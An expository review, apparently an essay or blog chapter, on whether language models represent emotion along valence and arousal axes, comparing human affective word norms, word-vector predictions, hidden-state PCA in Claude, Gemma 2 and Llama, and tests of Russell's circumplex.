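Warriner and colleagues doubted that the three dimensions are independent. Mohammad suspected that Warriner's raters had not understood the difference between valence and dominance, which have a correlation of 0.488 in his own scores.

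Another possible explanation is that the questions were worded differently. Warriner's raters reported how controlled or in control they felt, while Mohammad's judged whether a word is associated with being powerful or weak. *Earthquake* scores only 2.14 on Warriner's nine-point dominance scale even though earthquakes are powerful, and raters may have imagined being in one. Mohammad's 2025 instructions give *tyrant* as an example of a negative, strong word, but most people would presumably not feel in control when thinking of a tyrant.

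Warriner's question is closer to the sense of dominance that separates anger from fear, but the resulting ratings nearly duplicate the valence ratings. Mohammad's dominance scores are more independent of valence, but they describe the thing a word names at least as much as how people feel about it. A model axis that matches one set of dominance ratings may therefore not match the other. *Ousiometrics* (2021) reanalysed Mohammad's first lexicon and proposed replacing valence, arousal and dominance with power, danger and structure.

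### Predictions from word co-occurrence

Long before large language models, researchers counted which words appeared near each other or in the same documents, and compressed the counts into one vector per word. These vectors are static, meaning they stay the same whatever sentence the word appears in, like the entries in a model's embedding table.

Most studies then predicted a word's ratings from its nearest neighbours. To estimate the valence of *funeral*, for example, a program averages the valence ratings of the 30 other rated words with the most similar vectors. *Predicting Lexical Norms* (Vankrunkelsven, Verheyen and colleagues, 2018) reviewed this work and compared the results with those from vectors based on free association, in which people give the first three words that a cue brings to mind. The table gives correlations between predicted and human ratings.

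| Study and source of vectors | Words | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestgen and Vincze, English text | 953 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Recchia and Louwerse, English text | 2,327 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Vankrunkelsven and colleagues, Dutch text | 2,831 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Vankrunkelsven and colleagues, Dutch associations | 2,831 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Vankrunkelsven and colleagues, English associations | 8,770 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

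Paweł Mandera and colleagues compared several kinds of word vector and got their best results with skip-gram, a small neural network that learns vectors by predicting a word's neighbours. Even so, the correlations with human ratings were 0.69 for valence, 0.48 for arousal and 0.60 for dominance.

Arousal is the least well predicted dimension in all of the English results. In Dutch text, it is predicted almost as well as valence, and dominance is predicted least well. Noisy ratings probably account for much of the English gap, because Warriner's norms had about 20 raters per word, while the Dutch norms had 64 and a reliability of 0.97 for arousal. By the same correction as before, a predictor's correlation with Warriner's arousal ratings should not be much above √0.689, or 0.83. When Vankrunkelsven and colleagues corrected their association results for the reliability of the ratings, the correlations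 for arousal were 0.83 in English and 0.85 in Dutch. The true difference may be slightly larger, because the Dutch reliabilities include an adjustment for halving the number of raters that the English ones seem to lack.

Much of the success in predicting dominance could come from valence. The English associations predicted valence with a correlation of 0.86, and valence and dominance correlate at 0.717 in Warriner's ratings. A predictor that captured valence that well and contained nothing else about dominance would therefore still correlate with dominance at about 0.86 × 0.717, or 0.62. The actual figure was 0.75. Arousal, by contrast, has a U-shaped relationship with valence, since very pleasant and very unpleasant words are both more arousing than neutral ones. In Warriner's data, the correlation between valence and arousal is 0.27 among positive words and −0.29 among negative ones. These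 opposite trends largely cancel, so a direction that tracks pleasantness is a poor predictor of arousal.

*Semi-Supervised Affective Meaning Lexicon Expansion Using Semantic and Distributed Word Representations* (2017) also found evaluation (Osgood's term for valence) the easiest dimension to predict and potency (his term for dominance) the hardest. Valence is the easiest to predict in all of these comparisons, but the second easiest dimension depends on the norms and the method.

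Hollis and Westbury (2016), in *The principals of meaning*, asked whether affect would appear among the main axes of a vector space without any fitting. They used Google's 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors, trained on news text, for 12,344 words. Of the 300 raw dimensions, 208 correlated reliably with valence, 175 with arousal and 187 with dominance. Information about affect was spread thinly across many dimensions, and none could be singled out as the affective one.

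In the principal component analysis, the first component matched how often a word occurs (0.42) and the second how concrete it is (0.64). The fourth seemed to reflect how specialised a word's meaning is, with *intracranial* at one end and *grab* at the other. Valence matched the fifth component (0.50) and dominance the seventh (0.38), but no component matched arousal. Valence is therefore one of several properties that organise the general vocabulary. When a study finds that valence comes first among emotion words, its choice of words has already removed most of the variation in the other properties.

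By 2017 the predictions were good enough for some researchers to use them in place of human ratings. Hollis, Westbury and Lefsrud (2017) published estimates of valence, arousal, dominance and concreteness for 78,286 words. They acknowledged other psychologists' objection that the errors in such estimates are often not random and can create false relationships with other properties of words. The practice has still spread. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) cites norms for 14,031 Spanish words and a Persian set that its makers extrapolated from human judgements.

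### Predictions from hidden states

Sun and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on a language model. They ran 44,728 words from Mohammad's 2025 lexicon through Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time. They then projected the hidden state of each word's last token onto valence and arousal axes that they had already fitted to 27 emotions. The words' positions on these axes correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The best results came from early layers, the sixth for valence and the seventh for arousal.

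The 0.71 is impressive because the axes were never fitted to these words' ratings. The nearest-neighbour studies in the table did about as well, but they started with hundreds or thousands of rated words. An axis derived from emotional Reddit comments also separates pleasant from unpleasant words in general, most of which don't name emotions.

The arousal result is poor, with a correlation of 0.23, which corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation in the ratings. The same sort of axis had correlated at 0.87 with the arousal of the original 27 emotions. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak result to the lack of context in isolated words, since how arousing something is depends on the situation. For example, *fire* is alarming when shouted in a theatre but soothing in a description of a cottage.

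Context surely matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Mohammad's raters also saw the words without sentences, and their arousal scores were highly consistent, so disagreement between raters isn't the cause here. The static vectors contained no information about any particular sentence and still predicted arousal at 0.48 or better. I think the axis itself is a bigger part of the explanation.

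The lowest-arousal states among the 27 emotions include relief and sadness, but the lexicon also contains words rated even lower, such as *siesta* and *napping*. An axis learned from the narrower range may not extend to the wider one. Training a regression directly on the hidden states of rated words would be a fairer test of how much information about arousal those hidden states contain.

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) covered 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words. The researchers took the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into separate components, and compressed them into a three-dimensional map. In both languages, the map's dimensions correlated significantly with valence and arousal. With 9,215 words, however, a correlation as small as 0.04 would pass their significance test, so the size of each correlation matters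 far more than its significance. Each dimension also correlated with both ratings, so the map did not give valence and arousal separate axes.

Other researchers train a network on the ratings themselves. Plisiecki and Sobieszek (2024) did so in *Extrapolation of affective norms using transformer-based neural networks* because most languages lack large sets of word ratings. This helps fill the gaps, but the training can give the network a structure it did not have before.

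### Asking a model for ratings

The simplest method is to give a chatbot the same instructions as a human rater. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using the ANEW words and several sets of photographs. For one set of photographs, the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. As in the human ratings, very pleasant and very unpleasant pictures were rated the most arousing. GPT-4o's repeated answers varied less than answers from different people, so its ratings matched the human average better than they matched the variation between people.

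*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared several models with the Glasgow norms, another set of English word ratings. It also found that models generally agreed with human ratings less on dominance than on valence and arousal. Because sets of human norms differ so much on dominance, a low score may partly mean that a model interpreted the question differently from the Glasgow raters.

Good predictions of one word property don't guarantee good predictions of another. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.8 between model predictions and human ratings of word familiarity, rising to 0.9 after further training on human examples. In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), predictions of how memorable a word is had no correlation with human data without such training, though training on a few hundred examples generally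 fixed this.

Prompted ratings are also weaker evidence about geometry than hidden states are. A model could produce the right valence rating for *funeral* in many ways, so the rating alone does not show whether valence is an axis of the model's internal space.

### Are the published ratings in the training data?

ANEW, Warriner's norms and Mohammad's lexicon have been online for years, so a model may have seen the ratings in training and be partly repeating them. Conde and colleagues call this a chief concern for any model whose training data is secret, including open-weight models. Models do memorise some psychological material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four common questionnaires and found that they could recall items accurately and adjust their answers to reach a target score. That finding may not apply to lexicons,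 because a lexicon has tens of thousands of numbers, while a questionnaire has a few dozen items that many websites repeat.

Prompted models are the most exposed to this problem, and the choice of prompt can add to it. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) selected its instructions for GPT-4o by checking them against Warriner's 13,914 single-word ratings. This was reasonable because the aim was to rate new phrases, but those words can no longer serve as an independent test.

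Leakage is much less of a concern for the older vectors. Bestgen and Vincze used school and college reading material, which is unlikely to have contained tables of affective ratings, and still reached 0.71 for valence. Ordinary text therefore carries a good deal of information about valence, and a modern model could learn it without seeing the ratings in training.

Sun and colleagues' results are also hard to explain by memorisation. Mohammad's lexicon lists valence and arousal side by side, so memorising it should have helped the model with both, but the correlations were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Meta also released Llama 3.1 in 2024, before Mohammad published the ratings for about 25,000 of the lexicon's words in 2025. If the model had recalled the older ratings perfectly but had no information about the newer words, and valence varied equally in both groups, the overall valence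 correlation could not have exceeded about 0.66, which is below the observed 0.71. But the older words probably vary more, because Mohammad chose many of them for their emotional content. That would raise the limit, so the difference is only suggestive.

Comparing the correlation for the old entries with that for the new ones would be an easy and direct test, but an imperfect one, because Hollis, Westbury and Lefsrud had put machine estimates for 78,286 words online in 2017. Conde and colleagues favour fully open models such as OLMo 2 when these models perform well enough, because researchers can search their training text for the norms. New human ratings, collected after a model's training data ends and kept offline until the test is over, would give the most convincing answer.

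## Is valence the main axis?

PCA is a good way to test whether valence is a model's main emotional axis, because it finds the axis of greatest variance without using human valence ratings. Predicting those ratings from hidden states is a weaker test, since it can succeed even if valence is not the main axis. In Claude, six versions of Gemma 2 and several other models, the main axis found by PCA correlates with valence at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. With 171 emotions, this axis accounts for about 27 to 32 percent of the variance.

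### Early work on sentiment

Researchers found a similar axis well before they had emotion vectors. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network of 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no labels for which reviews were favourable, yet one unit separated positive from negative text. By applying a threshold to that unit alone, they classified 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent using all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text, it produced mostly positive or negative reviews, respectively.

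Product reviews are an unusually favourable case for finding valence, since the writer's opinion of the product affects nearly every sentence. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges and colleagues (2023) found that modern language models represent sentiment along a direction in their hidden states. Removing this direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy on film-review sentences by 38 percent, to 62 percent, where guessing would give about 50. Removing it only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 percent, so the model seems to store some of a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation that follows. Tigges and colleagues attribute nearly half of the total effect to the commas. The share is closer to a quarter if measured by the model's margin between the right and wrong answers, which fell by 71 percent when the direction was removed everywhere and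 by 18 percent when it was removed only at commas.

Both studies considered only positive and negative sentiment. They could not show whether that distinction outweighs the differences among fear, anger and sadness.

### Claude and Gemma

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic applied PCA to their 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first principal component (PC1) runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It explains 26 percent of the variance according to a figure caption and 27 percent according to the figure labels. If the variance were spread evenly over the 170 dimensions these vectors can span, each would explain 0.6 percent. PC1 has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of pleasure, which were available for 45 of the emotions. The researchers did not find this surprising and treated it as a sanity check. They expected that a simple embedding model, or even the emotion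 words alone, might give a similar structure.

The result could still have been specific to Claude, which had both written and read the stories and had been trained as an assistant. Hollowell therefore ran the replication on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no assistant training. Hollowell kept every choice that the Anthropic paper disclosed, and used layer 31 for the main analysis. Hollowell did not set numerical thresholds for success in advance, so whether the valence result counts as replicated is partly a judgement.

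PC1 explained 26.7 percent of the variance in Gemma, with *optimistic*, *kind* and *cheerful* at one end and *terrified*, *hysterical* and *frightened* at the other. It correlated with human pleasure ratings at 0.72, and none of 5,000 random shuffles of the emotion names produced a correlation that high. Its correlation with human arousal ratings was only −0.13, so PC1 is not an even blend of valence and arousal. Terror is still an odd extreme for a pure axis of pleasantness, because Russell's students put *miserable*, not *afraid*, almost directly opposite pleasure.

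The 95 percent interval for Gemma's correlation, 0.54 to 0.85, includes Claude's 0.81, so the gap between the models could easily be noise. Both correlations use the same 45 emotions, and a test that accounted for this could detect a smaller difference. But it would need Claude's position for each emotion, which Anthropic has published only as points on a chart. Hollowell judged from that chart that Claude's most pleasant emotions form a detached group at the far end of PC1, while Gemma's form a continuous cloud. A detached group can raise a linear correlation even if the model orders the emotions no better.

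The close match between 26.7 percent and Claude's 26 or 27 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the share depends heavily on the layer. In Gemma it peaks at 43 percent at layer 10, falls to about 27 percent around layer 31 and returns to about 42 percent at the last layer. The link with valence follows a different course:

| Layers of Gemma 2 27B | PC1's average share of variance | Average correlation with human valence |
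|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 29% | 0.47 |
| 12–21 | 35% | 0.48 |
| 22–26 | 29% | 0.69 |
| 27–34 | 27% | 0.74 |
| 35–40 | 27% | 0.74 |
| 41–45 | 32% | 0.65 |

PC1 therefore explains the most variance in a part of the network where it matches valence much less closely. Calling the 43 percent it explains at layer 10 "valence" would be misleading, because more than half of the variation in PC1 among the rated emotions has no linear relationship with the human ratings. The later layers give better evidence for a valence axis, although PC1 explains less of the variance there. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben et al., 2026) also found peak correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 using two other models and two other sets of stories.

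### Model size and instruction tuning

In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) tested whether the axis changes with model size or instruction tuning, which a single replication cannot show. Hollowell compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Google had trained the instruction-tuned versions further to follow users' requests. Hollowell ran the stories from the first study through all six models and again took the vectors from about two thirds of the way through each one. Before collecting the data, Hollowell preregistered the measures, the predicted directions and the smallest changes that would count.

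| Model | PC1's share of variance | Correlation with human valence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 31.6% | 0.711 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 31.9% | 0.764 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 29.8% | 0.715 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 29.2% | 0.777 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 26.7% | 0.720 |
| Gemma 2 27B, tuned | 27.3% | 0.772 |

PC1's share of the variance fell with model size, by 4.9 percentage points in the base models and 4.6 in the tuned ones. Hollowell had predicted a modest rise, and a change of one point would have been enough to count. Resampling the stories moved each share by about 0.1 points, and the fall also appeared without the cleaning step, so neither the sample of stories nor the cleaning explains it. PC1's correlation with valence hardly changed with size.

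Another way to describe the change is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions effectively share the variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues from PCA, it is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The earlier example with four emotions had eigenvalues of 4 and 1, which give a participation ratio of 25/17, so one strong axis and one weak one count as about 1.5 axes. In the base models, the ratio rose from 6.9 at 2B to 8.4 at 27B. The emotions were still as easy to tell apart in the larger models. In a check that was not preregistered, a simple classifier identified the emotion of unseen stories about equally well at every size.

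Size may not have caused the change, because the training method also differed. Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model but trained the 27B model from scratch. The six models are also far from independent, since they share a tokenizer and training data, and their tables of similarities between emotions agree at above 0.99. The study is strong evidence that the valence axis is stable within Gemma 2, but it is weaker evidence about language models in general than a study of six unrelated models would be.

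Instruction tuning raised the correlation with valence by 0.05 or 0.06 at every size, well below the preregistered minimum of 0.15, so Hollowell recorded no effect. That minimum was probably too strict, because it was set as if the base and tuned correlations came from different sets of emotions. A later bootstrap that used the same emotions for both found an average rise reliably above zero, so the effect is probably real, though small. It brings Gemma slightly closer to Claude, which has also been instruction-tuned. PC1's share changed by less than one point at every size, so most of the valence axis must come from learning to predict text rather than from instruction tuning.

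### Reddit comments and pictures

The Claude and Gemma results come from AI-written stories, but Sun and colleagues also found a valence axis using Reddit comments, so the axis is not an artefact of AI-written fiction. In Llama 3.1 8B, PC1 alone correlated with valence at 0.89 at layer 4 and above 0.80 in most middle layers. This does not show that Llama has a cleaner valence axis than Gemma, because the ratings were the model's own and 0.89 is the figure for the best layer.

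Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, tested three vision-language models. They built vectors for Ekman's six emotions from generated stories, photographs of faces, synthetic portraits and synthetic scenes. PC1 explained 30 to 46 percent of the variance and generally matched human valence better and more consistently than PC2 matched arousal. Of the six emotions, only happiness is clearly pleasant, so PC1 may owe much to the contrast between happiness and the other five.

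These higher shares aren't evidence that valence is stronger than in Claude, because PC1's share depends on the number of emotions compared. Six vectors with their mean subtracted span at most five dimensions, so PC1 would explain 20 percent of the variance even if the variance were spread equally. The same problem applies to the 59.5 percent that *Under Pressure* (2026) reports for PC1 in a small language model, which is based on only seven kinds of emotional framing, such as threat, shame and encouragement.

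### Nine emotion centroids

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) makes the much bolder claim that the same method finds a valence axis in text, images, sounds and recordings of brain activity, and that a classifier trained on one also works on the others. Radwan prepared about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral. Averaging the hidden states at the ends of each category's paragraphs gives nine points, called centroids, and their first principal component is the proposed valence axis. The method does not need paragraphs labeled as positive or negative.

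Most of the results use AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example falls further along the axis than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The axis from Llama 3 8B, built from a few hundred emotional paragraphs, scored 0.772 at separating praise from criticism in sentences from film reviews, against 0.828 for a classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. An axis built from only the nine emotion names scored 0.50, no better than guessing. The score rose with more text and was still rising at 50 paragraphs per emotion.

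The comparison with the trained classifier is too generous, though. Radwan chose the layer by its score on labelled sentences from the same benchmark, so the procedure used some positive and negative labels. The trained classifier also looks oddly weak. In another test on the same model, a similar classifier got 88 percent of the sentences right, which would normally correspond to an AUC well above 0.83. Radford and colleagues reached 91.8 percent accuracy on the benchmark in 2017.

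Radwan used the image model CLIP to build a new axis from about 50 pictures per emotion. Positions on this axis correlated at 0.636 with human valence ratings of 11,811 pictures. For sounds, an axis from the audio model CLAP had an average AUC of 0.906 across 50 categories of environmental noise. But both models had learned by matching pictures or sounds to written descriptions, so they could have picked up valence from language. Radwan suggests this explains CLAP's high score.

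The brain recordings are the most interesting case because the model that processed them had no exposure to language. They are electrical recordings (EEG) from 123 people watching emotional videos. The recipe failed on them, with PC1 scoring 0.512, which is about chance. Joy and fear lay at the same end of the axis, so it resembled arousal more than valence. Radwan reports replacing it with an axis fitted to positive and negative labels, which scored 0.720 on people left out of the fitting. The recordings therefore contain some information about valence, but the original PC1 suggests that valence is not their main axis.

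The transfer result is weaker still. Radwan trained a classifier on positions along one axis (text, image, sound or EEG) and applied it to positions along the other three. The classifier adjusts only a slope and an intercept. If the slope is positive, neither can change the order of the examples, and AUC depends only on that order, so the source of the training data makes no difference. Images score 0.961 whether the classifier learned from text, sounds or EEG, and sounds always score 0.764. Radwan counts twelve successful transfers, but they amount to four separate results, each measuring how well one kind of data's own axis separates positive from negative examples. Radwan also used positive and negative examples to decide which end of each axis was pleasant.

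Xing and colleagues give better evidence on what text and pictures share. Within a single model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion pointed in rather different directions, with a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31. The researchers then found the rotation that best mapped five of the text vectors onto the matching image vectors, and used it to predict the sixth image vector. For three of the four picture collections, the predicted and actual vectors had a cosine of 0.29 to 0.53, reliably better than chance. For the fourth, a set of real faces, the cosine was only 0.08 to 0.21. Text and pictures seem to produce a partly similar arrangement of emotions, which is a weaker finding than a single shared valence direction.

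### Why valence would come first

Recognizing emotion helps a model predict text because, as Sofroniew and colleagues point out, a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. This explains why a model would represent emotions but not, by itself, why valence should be the largest difference between them. Valence plausibly affects more of the text that follows than any finer distinction does. For example, whether a reviewer liked a product changes more of the words in the review than whether the reviewer is angry or disappointed. The 2017 sentiment unit fits this explanation, though only for reviews.

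People also put valence first in their judgements. Evaluation, or how good or bad something is, was one of Osgood's three factors for words of all kinds, and the first division in Shaver's tree is between positive and negative emotions. Models learn from text written by people who judge this way, and part of the valence axis is in the embedding table before any layer runs.

The list of emotions also favours valence, because most emotion words are clearly pleasant or unpleasant, which gives valence a large variance. For example, the variance is 1 if half the words score 1 and half score −1, but 0.5 if half score 0 and the rest divide equally between 1 and −1. In Hollis and Westbury's study of general vocabulary, where most words are fairly neutral, valence matched only the fifth component. In the earlier example with joy, calm, anger and sadness, removing joy and calm leaves two emotions that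 differ only in arousal, so arousal becomes PC1.

Hollowell tested whether the word list explains why 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the unpleasant half of PC1 in Gemma 2 27B. Human ratings were available for 161 of the words. Based on those ratings, 101 should have fallen on the unpleasant side, but only 88 did. The surplus of unpleasant emotions therefore comes from the word list, not from a negative bias in Gemma.

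These explanations are compatible. The word list cannot fully explain the result, because a varied list reveals valence only if the model represents it strongly. But the list does affect the share of variance that PC1 explains, so the 27 percent figure depends on these 171 words as well as on the model, whether Claude or Gemma.

### The largest axis and the rest

PC1 explains twice as much variance as PC2 in Gemma 2 27B, but it leaves 73 percent unexplained. The first three components explain 26.7, 13.4 and 11.6 percent, so even together they leave almost half of the variance unexplained. PC1 is also not identical to valence. Its correlation of 0.72 with human valence ratings means that the ratings account for about 52 percent of the variation in PC1 among the rated emotions, and Claude's correlation of 0.81 corresponds to about 66 percent. Some of the remainder may be noise in the ratings,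 and some is probably a real difference between the axis and what people mean by pleasantness.

A model that represented only valence could tell grief from delight but would confuse grief with terror, guilt and boredom. The simple classifier in Hollowell's second study had to choose among all 171 emotions, many of them on the same side of PC1, so it needed directions other than PC1 to distinguish them.

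The variance an axis explains is also a poor measure of its importance, as Lampinen and colleagues showed with their small network. Evidence that valence is important in a model has to come from other findings, such as the close match that Han, Chalmers and Izmailov found between the valence axis and an axis derived from reward. Among the Gemma 2 models, PC1 explains the smallest share of variance in the 27B models, so describing their emotion space by valence alone leaves out more than it would for the 2B models.

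## Is there an arousal axis, and do emotions form a circle?

Russell's circumplex requires arousal as a second axis, at right angles to valence. Language models carry information about arousal, but it does not reliably correspond to the second principal component (PC2). Which component matches arousal best depends on the list of emotions and the layer. The evidence for a circle is weaker still, because the published results fit several other shapes about as well.

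### How well PC2 matches arousal

Sofroniew and colleagues found that PC2 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.66 with human arousal ratings. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, where PC2 had almost no correlation with pleasantness (−0.02). *Playful*, *outraged* and *indignant* were at the activated end, and *nostalgic*, *serene* and *depressed* were at the calm end. PC2 also correlated at 0.64 with Mohammad's arousal scores and at 0.50 with Warriner's, so the match does not depend on one old set of ratings.

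The six Gemma 2 models that Hollowell compared later gave more varied results, although all six beat chance in a permutation test.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 0.66 |

The correlation seems to rise with model size, but this depends on which layer is used. The 0.50 for the 2B base model comes from layer 17, and one layer later the correlation is 0.66, almost the same as in the 27B model. Instruction tuning lowered the correlation at every size, although Hollowell had predicted a rise. The average drop was 0.08, well short of the preregistered minimum of 0.15.

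Sun and colleagues reached a more negative result with Llama 3.1 8B and 27 emotions. No single component correlated with arousal above 0.54.

### The emotion list and the layer

Hollowell suspected that the shorter list explained the disagreement and tested this by rerunning PCA on random subsets of 27 emotions drawn from the 171. PC2's median correlation with arousal fell to 0.43, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.19 to 0.65. In about two thirds of the subsets, arousal was no longer on PC2.

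PC2 and PC3 explain nearly the same amount of variance, so changing the list of emotions can rotate them or swap their order. When Hollowell refitted PCA to only the 45 emotions with human ratings, arousal moved to PC3 in all six Gemma models, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.77.

I think the size of the emotion set explains less of Hollowell's disagreement with Sun and colleagues than Hollowell concluded. A shorter list can explain why PC2 stops matching arousal, but not why Sun and colleagues found no strong match on any component, since one component still matched arousal well in the 45-emotion test. Differences in the texts may explain some of the remaining gap, because Van der Ben and colleagues found that the strength of the arousal axis varies with the story corpus.

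Depth has a similar effect. Through layer 26 of Gemma 2 27B, over half of the network, PC1 or PC3 generally matched arousal better than PC2 did. PC2's correlation with arousal was −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. It stayed positive from layer 27 onward and peaked at 0.74 at layer 38. The changes of sign matter less than the better match of other components, because the sign of a component is arbitrary.

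Combining PC2 and PC3 gives a steadier result:

| Layer of Gemma 2 27B | PC2 alone | PC2 and PC3 combined |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 31 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Sofroniew and colleagues noticed the same mixing of the two components in Claude but did not measure it. Arousal therefore seems to lie in the plane of PC2 and PC3, at an angle that changes from layer to layer. The layers must compute most of the arousal representation, because it is nearly absent from the embedding table.

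Hollowell counted an axis as replicated only if it held across different list sizes and depths. Arousal failed this test, even though its 0.67 almost exactly matches Claude's 0.66. The test is appropriate for the claim that PC2 *is* arousal, but too strict for the weaker claim that the model represents arousal. Hollowell's six-model study used an easier test, which required both axes to beat chance and arousal to be the weaker one. All six models passed.

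### Fitting an arousal axis to 27 emotions

Sun and colleagues therefore used ridge regression to fit each axis to several components of their GoEmotions vectors at once. To get the target ratings, they asked Llama to rate each of the 27 emotion words from −1 to 1 on valence and arousal, using three differently worded prompts, and averaged the answers. They then adjusted the fitted axes to be perpendicular.

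For Llama, the fitted axes correlated with the model's own ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The correlations were 0.96 and 0.79 for Qwen3 8B, and 0.97 and 0.81 for Qwen3 14B. Replacing the models' answers with Mohammad's human ratings raised the arousal correlations to 0.95 for Llama, 0.83 for Qwen3 8B and 0.87 for Qwen3 14B, so the result does not depend on using a model's own answers as the ratings.

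These figures are for the same emotions used for fitting. Sun and colleagues report no test on held-out emotions and do not give the number of components or the strength of the ridge penalty. Both matter a great deal with only 27 points. As calculated earlier, an ordinary regression on random ratings would reach about 0.62 with ten components, well below 0.87, but about 0.88 with 20. The ridge penalty would lower both chance figures by an unknown amount.

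The arousal fit also seems fairly loose. Sun and colleagues fitted each axis twice, once to the models' ratings and once to human ratings. The two valence axes had a cosine above 0.90 at every layer, so they were at most 26 degrees apart. For arousal, they report only that the cosine was above 0.65, which allows a gap of up to 49 degrees. Two quite different directions can apparently both fit the arousal ratings of the same 27 emotions. Predicting each emotion's rating from an axis fitted to the other 26 would be a better test.

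### What a circumplex requires

Even a perfect arousal axis would not establish a circumplex, because a filled disc, a square or a shapeless cloud can have the same two axes. Russell's model makes further predictions:

- The emotions lie at roughly the same distance from the centre, which is empty.
- They occupy the whole circumference, without a large gap.
- The similarity of two emotions depends only on the angle between them.
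- The two axes have equal variance, and any third axis is much weaker.

We can check the last prediction against the variance shares. In Gemma 2 27B, PC1 explains twice as much variance as PC2, so a ring in the plane of these two components would be an ellipse about 1.4 times as wide as it is tall. PC3 explains 11.6 percent of the variance, nearly as much as PC2. In Russell's study of people's feelings, by contrast, the third, fourth and fifth components together added only 13.1 percent.

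PC1's consistent match with valence also counts against a perfect circle. If the variance were equal on both axes, PC1 could point in any direction in the plane, so the match suggests that the space is stretched along the valence axis.

Testing the other predictions requires a plot or a direct measurement. Gemma's emotions occupy all four quarters of Hollowell's plot. *Outraged* and *nervous* are unpleasant and activated, *excited* and *cheerful* are pleasant and activated, *loving* and *hopeful* are pleasant and calm, and *depressed* and *sullen* are unpleasant and calm. This agrees with Russell, but it doesn't show that the emotions form a ring, because a filled disc would also occupy all four quarters.

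### Do the circularity scores show a ring?

Sun and colleagues tried to measure how circular the arrangement of emotions is. They placed the 27 emotion vectors on their fitted valence and arousal axes, drew the best-fitting circle, and measured each emotion's distance from its centre. Their circularity score is the mean distance divided by the standard deviation of the distances, so a perfect circle would score infinity. Llama scored 4.08, Qwen3 8B 3.13 and Qwen3 14B 2.76, each at a single layer.

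Those numbers need a comparison with shapes that are not rings. For a uniformly filled disc of radius 1, the mean distance from the centre is 2/3 and the variance is 1/18, which gives

(2/3) / √(1/18) ≈ 2.83

A round Gaussian cloud, densest in the middle, scores about 1.91. Qwen3 14B scores slightly below a filled disc and Qwen3 8B slightly above one. With only 27 points, a filled disc would often score anywhere between about 2 and 4 by chance. Llama's score is just outside that range, but it comes from layer 5 alone.

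The score also doesn't penalise gaps, so a half circle scores as well as a whole one, and so do four tight clumps at the ends of the axes. A high score can therefore be misleading. For example, a circle fitted in the same way to Llama's own ratings of the 27 words scores about 5.7, higher than any of the three models' internal layouts. But only four of the emotions (disappointment, relief, remorse and sadness) are below the circle's centre, and of those only relief is pleasant.

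The gap exists because the GoEmotions list contains very few calm emotions. Llama rated only sadness and disappointment below zero on arousal, and the average rating was 0.51. Sun and colleagues centred the data before fitting, so "low arousal" on their plot means below this fairly high average. Caring and gratitude therefore count as low, although Llama rated both as moderately activating.

A further problem is that the axes were chosen to reproduce the ratings, so the layout of the emotion vectors must partly resemble a plot of the ratings, whatever shape the vectors had before the fitting. Sun and colleagues correctly point out that their method does not strictly guarantee a circle, but it could still favour one.

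### A V instead of a circle

Choi and Weber also used GoEmotions, but they reported a V shape, with neutral comments at the bottom, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. In this model, arousal rises as valence gets stronger in either direction, much as it does in Warriner's word ratings. Some recent psychologists prefer this shape to Russell's circle.

The two theories differ on particular emotions. Russell's circle requires some emotions that are clearly pleasant but calm, such as serenity, some that are clearly unpleasant but calm, such as depression, and some that are activated but neither pleasant nor unpleasant. None of these fit well on a V. GoEmotions has few such emotions, so it is a poor list for choosing between the theories. It also has a neutral category, which Choi and Weber plotted as its own point and Sun and colleagues subtracted from every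 other emotion.

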